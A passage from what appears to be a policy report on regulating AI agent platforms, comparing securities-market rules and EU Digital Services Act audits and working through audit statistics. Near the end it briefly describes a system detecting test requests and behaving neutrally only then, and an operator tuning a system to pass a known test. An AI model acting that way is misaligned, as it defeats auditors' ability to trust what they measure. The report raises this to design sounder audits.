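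The ban on anti-steering rules needs the most adaptation. A phone app can display a message that the same room costs €20 less on the hotel's website. A plugin can send that message too, but the orchestrator writes the answer the user sees and may leave the message out. To have the same effect, the ban would have to be extended to require the orchestrator to pass on a cheaper direct offer, at least when the user has asked about price.

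Admission would be worth more if operators also had to honour a user's choice of supplier. If a traveller asked for a particular hotel group, the orchestrator would have to call that group's plugin and could suggest alternatives only alongside it. This would help well-known brands and users with settled habits, but not a new guesthouse that no traveller knows to ask for, because it depends entirely on how the orchestrator ranks it.

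## Order routing and self-regulation: lessons from securities exchanges

App-store rules barely cover which supplier gets each request. Securities law covers a similar choice, because an investor who wants to buy shares relies on someone else to decide where the order goes. The United States and the European Union both regulate that decision in detail, though not all of their rules would suit an orchestrator.

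### Who handles an order

When an investor taps "buy" for 100 Apple shares in a phone app, the broker that owns the app acts for the customer and chooses where to send the order. The broker may send it to an exchange, such as Nasdaq, which matches orders from many buyers and sellers. It may instead use an alternative trading system (ATS), a private venue that does much the same job under lighter rules, or a dealer, which sells from its own holdings and earns the difference between its buying and selling prices.

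Under US law, a system is an exchange if it brings together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and matches them by established, non-discretionary methods, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) sets out. An exchange must register with the SEC, write rules for its members and discipline those who break them, which makes it a self-regulatory organisation. An alternative trading system (ATS) meets the same definition but needn't register as an exchange if it follows Regulation ATS. In return, it may not govern its subscribers' conduct beyond their trading on its system, and it can discipline them only by excluding them.

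An orchestrator combines these roles. It acts for the user as a broker does and brings users and suppliers together as a venue does. If the operator owns one of the suppliers, it is also in a dealer's position. But an orchestrator uses discretion, so it would probably fail the American test for an exchange even if it handled securities.

The EU's directive on investment firms and trading venues, MiFID II, has a closer parallel to agent platforms in its "organised trading facility", a venue for bonds and derivatives whose operator may use discretion in matching orders. The operator owes its clients best execution and, with narrow exceptions, may not fill their orders with its own group's money.

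### What the law requires of them

In the US, an alternative trading system (ATS) must offer fair access to trading in a stock only if it handled at least 5 per cent of that stock's average daily volume during at least four of the preceding six months, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 301(b)(5) under Regulation ATS* (2020). The SEC originally set the threshold at 20 per cent, according to Markets Media. An ATS that meets the threshold must have written standards for admission, apply them fairly and report its refusals to the SEC. A venue that only matches customers' hidden orders at public market prices is exempt, unless its operator trades against those customers. The EU's MiFID II requires every trading venue to have transparent and non-discriminatory access rules, whatever its volume.

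Exchanges also need permission to change their rules. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires them to file each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment before approving or rejecting it. Fee changes can take effect on filing, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. An ATS for stocks doesn't need approval, but it must publish a description of how it works and give 30 days' notice of a material change.

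Rule 605 requires public statistics on the quality of execution, such as speed and price. Rule 606 requires brokers to report publicly every quarter where they sent customers' orders and what payments they received from those venues. American brokers may take such payments if they disclose them. The EU bans these payments for retail clients' orders, and the last national exemptions expired on 30 June 2026.

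A broker also owes its customers best execution, which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available. MiFID II lists the factors, including price, costs, speed and the likelihood that the trade will go through. In the United States, Rule 611 also requires venues to have procedures against filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. If one exchange offers Apple shares at $200.00, another generally may not fill a buy order at $200.01. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind this rule. It argued that the rule had raised costs and limited brokers' choices, and that the duty of best execution made it unnecessary. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports an SEC official's view that the rule will probably end in the first quarter of 2027.

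Regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options, to detect manipulation. Its 2025 budget was more than $248 million, compared with an estimate of $55.8 million in 2016, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, which created the trail, as part of a plan to fix its governance and funding (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC is also considering whether it has the resources to take over oversight of the trail.

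Regulation SCI requires exchanges and larger ATSs to test their systems, report serious failures to the SEC, and keep backups that let them reopen by the next business day after a major disaster. An ATS falls under the rule if it handles at least 1 per cent of all US stock trading, or at least 5 per cent of trading in a single stock and 0.25 per cent of the total, in four of six months. MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists pre-trade risk limits, kill switches and comprehensive records among the duties of firms that trade by algorithm.

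### Pipeline's hidden trader

Pipeline Trading Systems ran an alternative trading system (ATS) for investors who trade large blocks of shares. A pension fund that wants a million shares tries to hide the order, because others who learn of it can buy first and push up the price. Pipeline opened in September 2004 as a "dark pool", a venue that reveals little or nothing about its customers' orders. When a customer placed a large order, the stock's symbol turned orange on the other customers' screens, but they couldn't see the price or whether the customer was buying or selling. Two matching market orders traded at the midpoint between the best public buy and sell prices.

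Pipeline advertised a refuge from "predators" and promised "natural" trading partners, which its customers took to mean other investors. The SEC's settled order, *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), found that these customers were mostly trading with a firm owned by Pipeline's parent company. This affiliate took part in 97.5 per cent of the volume in the first four months and about 80 per cent over the period to the end of 2009. When it guessed that a customer was buying, it bought the same stock elsewhere and then sold it to the customer on Pipeline. The company twice renamed the affiliate to obscure the connection.

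In June 2009 Pipeline's compliance officer assured customers that all subscribers were "treated equally". But the affiliate had a data feed that recorded exactly when each symbol turned orange, and Pipeline had refused the same feed to at least one other firm. The affiliate also influenced the minimum order sizes, which Pipeline advertised as a defence against predators. Pipeline suspended other users about twice a year for exploiting the system but never suspended the affiliate.

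Pipeline also chose how to measure whether customers were treated well. It compared the customer's price with the average market price in the ten minutes before and after the trade. Suppose a stock costs $20.00 when a fund orders 100,000 shares. The affiliate's buying pushes the price to $20.10, and fifteen minutes later the affiliate sells the fund the shares at $20.09. By Pipeline's measure the fund has saved $1,000, but it has paid $9,000 more than the shares cost when it placed the order. The SEC found that prices moved more before trades with the affiliate than before trades between customers, though it accepted that other factors may have caused much of the difference. Pipeline had introduced the measure partly to protect customers, by paying the affiliate's traders more when they scored well on it.

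Most customers' contracts mentioned that unspecified affiliates might trade on the system. This was true but of little use to customers, who needed to know how much of the trading the affiliate did. Pipeline knew that the full facts could drive customers away, and it left the affiliate out of its SEC filings until March 2010. The deception lasted more than five years despite the duty to file, but that duty gave the SEC a clear violation to charge.

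Pipeline paid $1 million and two executives paid $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges* (2011). The affiliate made $32.2 million in trading profits from 2008 to 2010, although its costs exceeded its gains over the whole time it operated.

A similar case followed at ITG, another dark pool operator. Mondaq's *SEC Sanctions Dark Pool Operator and Affiliated High Frequency Trader* describes how ITG's trading unit could see that a subscriber would pay $10.02 for a share, buy it elsewhere for $10.00 and sell it to the subscriber at the higher price. In 2018 the SEC adopted rules that make ATSs for stocks publish details of their own and their affiliates' trading. An AI operator that sold travel could exploit what it knows about customers more easily than Pipeline's affiliate could, because users tell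 their assistant what they want and often how much they will pay.

### The missing eighths

Two professors found the Nasdaq problem from outside the exchange, using public prices. In 1994, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Nasdaq's dealers published the prices at which they would buy and sell each stock, and competition should have kept the gap between the two small. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

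When every dealer quotes in quarters of a dollar, the gap between the best buying and selling prices can't be smaller than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the quoted prices would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were 12.5 cents.

National newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd-eighth quotes, and the average bid-ask spread fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day.

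The Justice Department (1996) began investigating that summer and settled with 24 firms two years later. It alleged that dealers enforced the practice by phoning traders who had entered an odd eighth, telling them to correct it, and often refusing to deal with those who wouldn't. The same dealers traded with one another in eighths on a separate system. Under the settlement, each firm had to record a sample of its traders' calls, and officials could turn up unannounced to listen.

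Economists disagreed about how much of this was collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that preference trading, in which brokers send orders to favoured dealers whatever price those dealers quote, explains the pattern without collusion. A dealer who gets the orders anyway gains little by quoting a better price. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, starts from the finding that gaps were wider where dealers avoided odd eighths. He discloses that he was a consultant to investors suing the dealers. The sudden change on 27 May favours the collusion explanation, since the economics of trading Microsoft shares are unlikely to have changed overnight. Preference trading is still a warning for agent markets, because if an orchestrator sends work to favoured suppliers regardless of their offers, the others have little reason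 to improve theirs.

The data most useful to researchers can also help a cartel, and public quotes may have helped the dealers keep the gap wide. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that dealers could identify and punish anyone who narrowed the gap, because each quote carried its dealer's name. They predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, and their results supported this.

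### Counterparts for agent platforms

Each of these duties has a possible counterpart for a company that routes tasks between agents.

| Duty in securities markets | Counterpart on an agent platform | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fair access | Written admission standards and a record of refusals | Deciding how to measure a platform's share |
| Filing of rule changes | 30 days' notice of new ranking factors, fees or treatment of the operator's own services | Models change often, and notice can help manipulators |
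| Order-handling statistics | A public log of routing shares by supplier, with ownership and payments | Small categories could expose users or help suppliers collude |
| Best execution | A reasonable search on the user's criteria, with a record of the offers | Services differ in quality |
| Market surveillance | A protected record of requests, offers and rankings for regulators | Cost, and the privacy of conversations |
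| System resilience | Backups, outage reports and a switch that stops faulty agents from buying | Suppliers depend on tests they can't run themselves |

The size threshold for fair access would need a new definition. If regulators copied the 5 per cent figure and applied it to a platform's share of all visits to online shops, no assistant in France would meet it, because all agents together account for less than 5 per cent of visits there. If they counted only purchases made through agents, a small assistant might qualify in some niche. A separate threshold for each kind of task, like the American one for each stock, would at least cover an operator that dominates hotel bookings but is unimportant for groceries.

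A routing log would be most informative if it also covered price. Suppose several booking services sell the same rooms on terms that are identical apart from price, and each search leads to one booking. If the operator's own service has the lowest price in 30 per cent of searches but gets 60 per cent of the bookings, at least half of its bookings came from searches in which a rival was cheaper. There may be a good reason, such as better customer support, but the operator would have to give it. Publishing the figures a few months late, and without individual prices, would make them less useful to suppliers who wanted to police a cartel.

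Such figures are useful only if people read them. MiFID II required venues to publish reports on execution quality and brokers to name their five main venues each year. EU lawmakers suspended the venues' reports in 2021 after hearing that hardly anyone read them, and later abolished both requirements. Christie and Schultz, by contrast, found the missing eighths by examining the quotes themselves. Researchers would therefore probably learn more from detailed records of the offers an orchestrator received than from a summary designed by the operator, as Pipeline's measure of good treatment was.

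A company can't give notice of how every model update will affect its rankings, since it may retrain a model for unrelated reasons and not know exactly how the results will shift. It could reasonably give notice of decisions that people make, such as starting to count commissions in its rankings. Security fixes would need an exception, with an explanation afterwards.

### When there is no best price

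Apple shares are interchangeable, so a broker's customer can compare prices and see whether a trade was bad. Hotel rooms differ in noise, location and breakfast, and two translation agents may differ in ways the user can't judge even after reading the results. A rule like 611 would make little sense for such services, because no public screen can show the best offer. Even for shares, price isn't the only thing that matters. MiFID II's list of factors includes others, and American critics of Rule 611 object that it puts the displayed price ahead of other considerations.

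Best execution carries over better because it mainly governs how the broker chooses. An orchestrator could be required to search a reasonable range of suppliers, compare them by what the user asked for, and regularly check whether its usual choices still perform well. A regulator could examine this without deciding which hotel was best. The duty would be strict when the same flight is available at two prices, but it would weaken as requests became vaguer. If a user asked for "somewhere nice by the sea", an operator could defend almost any choice.

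Exchange rules also rely on the broker and the venue being separate, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. A broker that gets poor prices from one venue can send its next order elsewhere. When one company runs both the assistant and the marketplace, there is no independent broker to do this. Organised trading facilities are banned from filling clients' orders with their group's own money, which addresses the worst form of this conflict of interest. An equivalent rule for agent platforms would stop an operator from routing tasks to suppliers it owns. Compliance would be easy to check, but users would lose the operator's own service even when it was the best one.

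### Designing the market itself

Some researchers propose building the rules of exchange into agent markets from the start. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that none of the agent protocols determines who gets something scarce when many agents want it. It describes a method in which each agent reports a few weights, such as how much its user cares about price or battery life, and an algorithm matches users to products. The method is quick and treats identical reports identically, but an agent might get its user a better match by misreporting what the user wants. The author has a commercial tie to a company developing a trading design that the paper also describes.

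The same paper shows that an open system with public records can still have a Pipeline problem. No company owns the Ethereum blockchain, but whoever controls the order of trades can profit from that control. A "block builder" sees pending trades, decides their order and can insert its own. Traders can exploit this by buying just before someone else's purchase, letting that purchase go through at a higher price, and selling immediately afterwards.

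In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether a venue can use its routing rule to make dealers compete. The venue in their simulated market announced in advance how strongly it would favour dealers with narrower gaps between their buying and selling prices. It did this mostly when public data suggested that trading was low-risk. Compared with acting at random times, this reduced customers' costs in all 20 groups of trained dealers, by an average of 0.040 of a tick, the smallest price step. With a tick of one cent, that is 40 cents on 1,000 shares. Costs rose when the announcement was out of date or when better quotes didn't bring more orders. The saving is tiny and the dealers were simulated, but the result suggests that a published ranking rule works only if suppliers can rely on it.

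### Self-regulation and its capture

Exchanges police their own members, and so did the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body responsible for Nasdaq. The case for self-regulation is that insiders understand the trade and the industry pays for the work. According to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, such a body must by law have fair procedures for disciplining members and refusing access, and its rules may not unfairly discriminate among customers or dealers. Members can appeal to the SEC, but a developer whose plugin an AI operator removes has no comparable right.

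The Nasdaq affair shows how self-regulation can fail. The SEC found that the NASD knew of facts pointing to the pricing convention by 1990 but didn't investigate properly. It was also lax in enforcing the rule that dealers must honour their published prices, and the SEC blamed dealers' undue influence over the NASD's regulatory work. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* reported that the findings vindicated a few small firms that had tried to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices and had complained of retaliation by other dealers and the NASD.

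The NASD then gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, put regulation and the running of the market into separate subsidiaries, and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. These reforms didn't remove the conflict between running a market and regulating it. After a later investigation of the NASD and Nasdaq, the SEC's enforcement director was still warning about that tension, according to Investment Executive.

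A self-regulatory body for AI operators could hear suppliers' complaints, inspect routing records and fine members, none of which the protocol foundations do. It would be easier to capture than the NASD, which had thousands of member firms, because three companies hold most of the market for assistants. Those companies would also be competitors meeting regularly to discuss fees and access, which is risky in itself. Suppliers and users would need a majority on the body's board from the start. They would also need a public authority above it that could reject its rules and censure it, as the SEC censured the NASD.

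## Ranking and audit: lessons from recommender systems

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products to show a user and in what order, much as an orchestrator ranks hotels. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates these systems and requires the largest platforms to pay for and publish a yearly audit. Platforms are now publishing the third round. Anyone designing an audit for agent platforms can learn a lot from these audits, mainly from their failings, because most auditors declined to judge the ranking itself.

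### What the Digital Services Act requires

Some of the Act's duties apply to most online platforms, and others only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names Meta, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com among the companies on the list of these larger services, which ChatGPT joined in August 2026 as a search engine. The table draws on KPMG's summaries of the duties in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Its last column covers what a hotel would gain if an assistant that ranked it had a similar duty.

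| Article | Platforms | Duty | What a hotel would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Most | Give specific reasons for restricting content, with the facts, the rule and the ways to appeal | Reasons for a delisting, but not for a low rank |
| 20 | Most | Run a free complaint system and decide promptly and fairly | An answer from the operator |
| 21 | Most | Deal with an outside dispute body of the user's choice, and pay the fees if the user wins | A second opinion, though not a binding one |
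| 27 | Most | State the main ranking criteria in plain language | Knowledge of what counts |
| 38 | Very large | Offer a ranking that doesn't use profiling, meaning predictions from personal data | A chance with users whose history favours other hotels |
| 34, 35 | Very large | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | Little, unless unfair ranking counts as such a risk |
| 37 | Very large | Pay for a yearly independent audit | An outside check on the other duties |
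| 40 | Very large | Give data to approved researchers | Evidence that no hotel could collect alone |

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers content that a platform restricts because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A hotel ranked fortieth has broken no rule, so the platform owes it no explanation under Article 17. The systemic risks covered by the Act are mostly risks to the public, such as illegal products, damage to elections and harm to children. An operator that favoured its own hotel could hurt rivals and overcharge travellers without clearly creating any of these risks.

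The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 does more for suppliers. Article 5 requires marketplaces to state in their terms which main parameters determine ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. If a business can pay for a better position, the terms must explain how. Search engines must publish a similar description. Article 7 requires both to disclose any better treatment of their own products but doesn't forbid it. Neither article requires a company to reveal its algorithm. The operator in the routing example would therefore have to disclose that payments affect ranking, but it could probably keep the weight *w* secret, even though the harm to users depends on it.

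In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, among other changes, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Businesses would lose the regulation's ranking rules, advance notice of new terms, and the right to end their contracts because of those terms. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines, so lawmakers would have to renegotiate that Act first. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report on the package in June 2026, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Both the Parliament and the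 member states' governments must agree to the repeal.

### What the published audits concluded

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) counted 19 reports in the first round, published in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or explains why it can't reach one.

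In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. Failing one duty is normally enough for a negative overall opinion, so the results for particular duties are more informative.

| Duty | Negative conclusions, first round | Negative conclusions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
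| Ranking disclosure and the option without profiling | 13–25% | 0% |
| Reasons for restricting content | 26% | 5% |
| Telling people what happened to their reports of illegal content | 15% | 43% |
| Telling users the outcome of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Outside dispute settlement | 0% | 5–10% |

KPMG, which compiled these figures, is one of the auditors, and the second round included four new platforms. Some of the improvement is probably real, since platforms had a year to write missing policies and fix their disclosures. But auditors said many platforms still gave too little detail about how much weight each ranking criterion carries.

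A platform can also improve its results by changing its auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to find a platform in breach of its risk duties. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X's second report contained no negative conclusion on any single duty. Given X's response to FTI, the change of auditor is hard to see as routine, although Albert notes that the Act allows such changes and some other EU audit rules require them from time to time.

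An auditor can still criticize the platform that pays it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the latest round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to introduce site-wide age checks, and FTI rejected its reasons.

### What the auditors left out

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY agreed with Meta not to provide "opinions of legal interpretation". EY often relied on Meta's definitions of the Act's vague terms. For Facebook, Meta defined handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year. An audit that relies on these definitions checks whether Meta follows its own reading of the law, which may be more lenient than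 the law itself.

EY's audit report on YouTube expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn included similar disclaimers. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, and found that the main ranking parameters matched the published ones. This check is useful, but it doesn't show what the ranking tends to promote.

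Facebook and Instagram both offered a feed without profiling, but the setting didn't persist, so users who chose it could end up back in the personalised feed. Campaign groups noticed this, but EY didn't mention it. An auditor could have discovered the problem by choosing the option, closing the app and opening it again. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which studies the first audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, also argues for auditing the algorithms themselves.

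Auditors also avoided judging compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main risk duties, because the Commission might hold important evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes several large audit firms had recommended this approach, and Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the approach in the Act. The firms' concern is understandable, but they could state a conclusion and warn readers that the Commission may know more. FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation.

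AliExpress's first auditor gave no conclusion on the company's main risk duties. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress for breaching those duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that the company had overestimated how well its system detected illegal products and underestimated its moderators' workload.

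Temu's case shows the value of testing what a platform delivers. The company had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping. For its investigation, the European Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that Temu seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal items and did not properly assess how its recommender system could spread them.

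### Fines, complaints and access to data

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million that July. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, describes the AliExpress fine as the largest under the Act up to then. The maximum is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. None of these fines was for ranking businesses unfairly. The Commission fined X over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data, according to Entrepreneur's *EU Fines AliExpress a Record $629 Mn Over Illegal, Counterfeit Goods* (2026).

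X is challenging its fine with support from the United States, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports, and AliExpress said it planned to appeal. In October, the Commission backed Temu's plan to correct its violations, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The Commission has since preliminarily found that Temu also did too little to reduce the risk of illegal products.

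Enforcement is slow. The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and announced provisional findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It believes the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments for Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest this, but if the findings are right, the assessments did little to make it fix a problem it already knew about.

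The complaint system should give individuals a quicker remedy, but some platforms' decision notices omitted information about outside dispute bodies, which people are unlikely to use if they don't know about them. The Commission has started to evaluate the Digital Services Act, including its dispute procedures, and aims to finish by November 2027 (the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, 4 December 2026).

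Rules adopted in July 2025 clarify how researchers at recognised institutions can apply for platforms' non-public data, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains. Agent platforms need similar rules even more than social networks do, because an assistant has no public posts for outsiders to study.

### Records an agent platform should keep

Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a small finance team whose agent sorts invoices. Someone installs an extension advertised as reconciling them automatically and gives it broad access to email and files. A week later, a supplier calls because a confidential attachment has gone to outsiders. Nobody can tell which extension sent it, and the marketplace can't confirm who published the extension or whether disabling it stops it.

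Bouzoukas concludes that a marketplace isn't ready to distribute extensions on a large scale unless its records show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. Such records are useful when an agent did something wrong, but they don't help a hotel that never received a request, because nothing of the hotel's ever ran. To audit routing, the operator must also record the choice between suppliers, which the last three rows below cover.

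| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Agents and tools, with their publishers and versions; the model version; start times | A hotel plugin, version 4.2, at 10:02 |
| With what access? | Permissions, who granted them, and the data passed on | Dates and budget, but not the calendar |
| What did it change? | Messages, bookings, payments and files | A room reserved for three nights |
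| When did it stop? | End time, and any attempt to act afterwards | Card access ended at 10:06 |
| Who else was available? | Suppliers considered, offers received and their arrival times | 40 hotels, 31 of which received no request |
| Why did this offer win? | The user's criteria, the scores and the ranking rules then in force | Price, distance and reviews |
| Who gained? | Ownership, commissions and advertising payments | The operator owns the winning hotel |

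The record should contain the inputs and scores, not just an explanation the model wrote afterwards, which may not reflect what determined the choice. The operator also needs to keep old model versions and instructions for some time. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a strange booking from March may have only November's system to test.

Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the percentage of extensions that have verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and the typical time it takes to disable and remove a malicious extension. An operator could manipulate these figures, for example by waiting to label a difficult case malicious until it is ready to act. Independent reviewers should therefore be able to sample the underlying records.

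Records can be false too, since the operator writes them. To make later changes detectable, the operator can include in each entry a digital fingerprint computed from the previous entry, and deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every day. If anyone later altered an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. This doesn't stop the operator from writing a false entry in the first place, so an auditor should also send a few hundred requests of its own and check that the log describes them correctly.

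### Log inspection, test accounts and experiments

Log inspection has the widest coverage, because an auditor can examine millions of real requests. The auditor can find that the operator's hotel wins more often than expected from its prices, or that its share rose the week the ranking rules changed. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether the difference was caused by ownership or by something else, such as a better location.

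Auditors can use test accounts to pose as customers and see the answers that customers see. This doesn't require the operator's permission, so it is the natural method for journalists and consumer groups. Auditors can also complete a purchase and check what arrives, as the Commission's testers did on Temu. The method is limited because an outsider can't change who owns a hotel to see whether the answers change, just as the Autorité de la concurrence couldn't change who owned YouTube.

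An auditor can isolate the effect of ownership by experimenting on a copy of the operator's system and changing only a hotel's listed owner. Using a copy avoids giving real customers false information about who owns the hotel. The operator might supply a copy that behaves better than the live system, but the auditor can check for this by replaying past requests from the log and comparing the copy's choices with the recorded ones.

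The methods work best together. Auditors can use logs to identify the markets where the operator's services do suspiciously well, test accounts to check the logs, and experiments to find the cause. An auditor with the resources for only one method would get the best evidence about self-preferencing from an experiment, but it would require the most cooperation.

### How many trials an audit needs

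Suppose an auditor repeatedly shows the system two hotel offers and labels one of them, chosen at random, "owned by the operator". If the system ignores the label, it should choose the labelled offer 50 per cent of the time, even if one hotel is much better, because the better hotel gets the label in half of the trials.

Now suppose the label actually raises the chance of winning to 55 per cent. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this (the test's power) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the system is neutral. The required number of independent trials is approximately

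*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 783.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. With 783 trials, the auditor would report favouritism if the labelled offer won about 419 times (53.5 per cent) or more. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

| Labelled offer wins | Independent trials needed |
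|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 53% | 2,178 |
| 52% | 4,904 |

A 55 per cent win rate for labelled offers can hide a strong preference for them. Suppose only a fifth of the pairs are close enough for the label to make a difference, and the labelled offer wins 75 per cent of those. If it wins half of the remaining pairs, the overall figure is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55 per cent. Auditors should therefore include many closely matched pairs.

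Repeating the same prompt adds less information than using a new one. Suppose the auditor writes 100 prompts, places the label once for each and sends each prompt eight times. If the same hotel wins all eight times, the repeats add almost nothing. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 8 and *r* = 0.3, the 800 trials provide only as much information as about 258 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the 55 per cent effect falls from about 80 to 36 per cent. Placing the label afresh for every trial largely solves this problem, but 100 prompts about hotels in Lisbon still provide little evidence about flights or translation.

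Personalisation can hide favouritism from an auditor who uses new test accounts. The system might favour the operator's hotels only for people who have booked them before. If these people make up a quarter of users, and the label wins 70 per cent of the time for them and 50 per cent for everyone else, the average over all users is 55 per cent. New test accounts would show 50 per cent, however many trials the auditor ran. The auditor needs accounts with realistic histories, or anonymised histories to load into the test copy. Each trial should also start from the same saved state, since an assistant that remembers the previous trial may repeat its answer.

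A system may also detect that it is being tested, because new accounts that send hundreds of neatly worded hotel requests look different from real travellers. Suppose the system detects 40 per cent of the trials and behaves neutrally in those. The measured figure falls from 55 to 53 per cent, so the auditor needs 2,178 trials instead of 783. If the system detects every trial, no number of trials will reveal the bias. Auditors could make detection harder by mixing the test requests with replayed real ones and varying their timing and wording.

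Passing the test doesn't prove that a system is neutral. If the labelled offer won 51 per cent of 783 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47.5 to 54.5 per cent. The system might also ignore the label and identify the operator's hotel by its name, web address or loyalty scheme. A thorough auditor would vary those signs of ownership as well and test payments separately.

### Objections to such audits

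**Privacy.** These logs could reveal a great deal about users, and a trip's dates and destination may identify a traveller even without a name. But most of the audit doesn't require whole conversations. The operator could keep a summary of each request, such as "central, under €900, three nights", and delete the original wording after a short time. Auditors could examine the entries in a secure setting and take away only totals. Experiments can use invented requests. Some risk remains, especially for health or legal advice, where even a short summary is sensitive. For those subjects it may be better to keep fewer records and rely more on experiments, although this would make individual complaints harder to investigate.

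Trade secrecy is a weak argument against confidential inspection, although it gives operators good reason not to publish their ranking formulas. Under the DSA, platforms must give auditors all relevant data and may remove sensitive information from the published report. A label experiment reveals even less to the auditor, who needs to see only the offers and the choices.

Suppliers who knew the exact ranking weights could tailor their offers to the formula instead of improving their service. The Platform-to-Business Regulation therefore requires platforms to disclose the main ranking criteria, but not details that would help people manipulate results. An operator could likewise tune its system to pass a known test. The audit standard should therefore be public (for example, that ownership must not change the order of otherwise identical offers), but the test prompts should stay secret until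 the audit is over.

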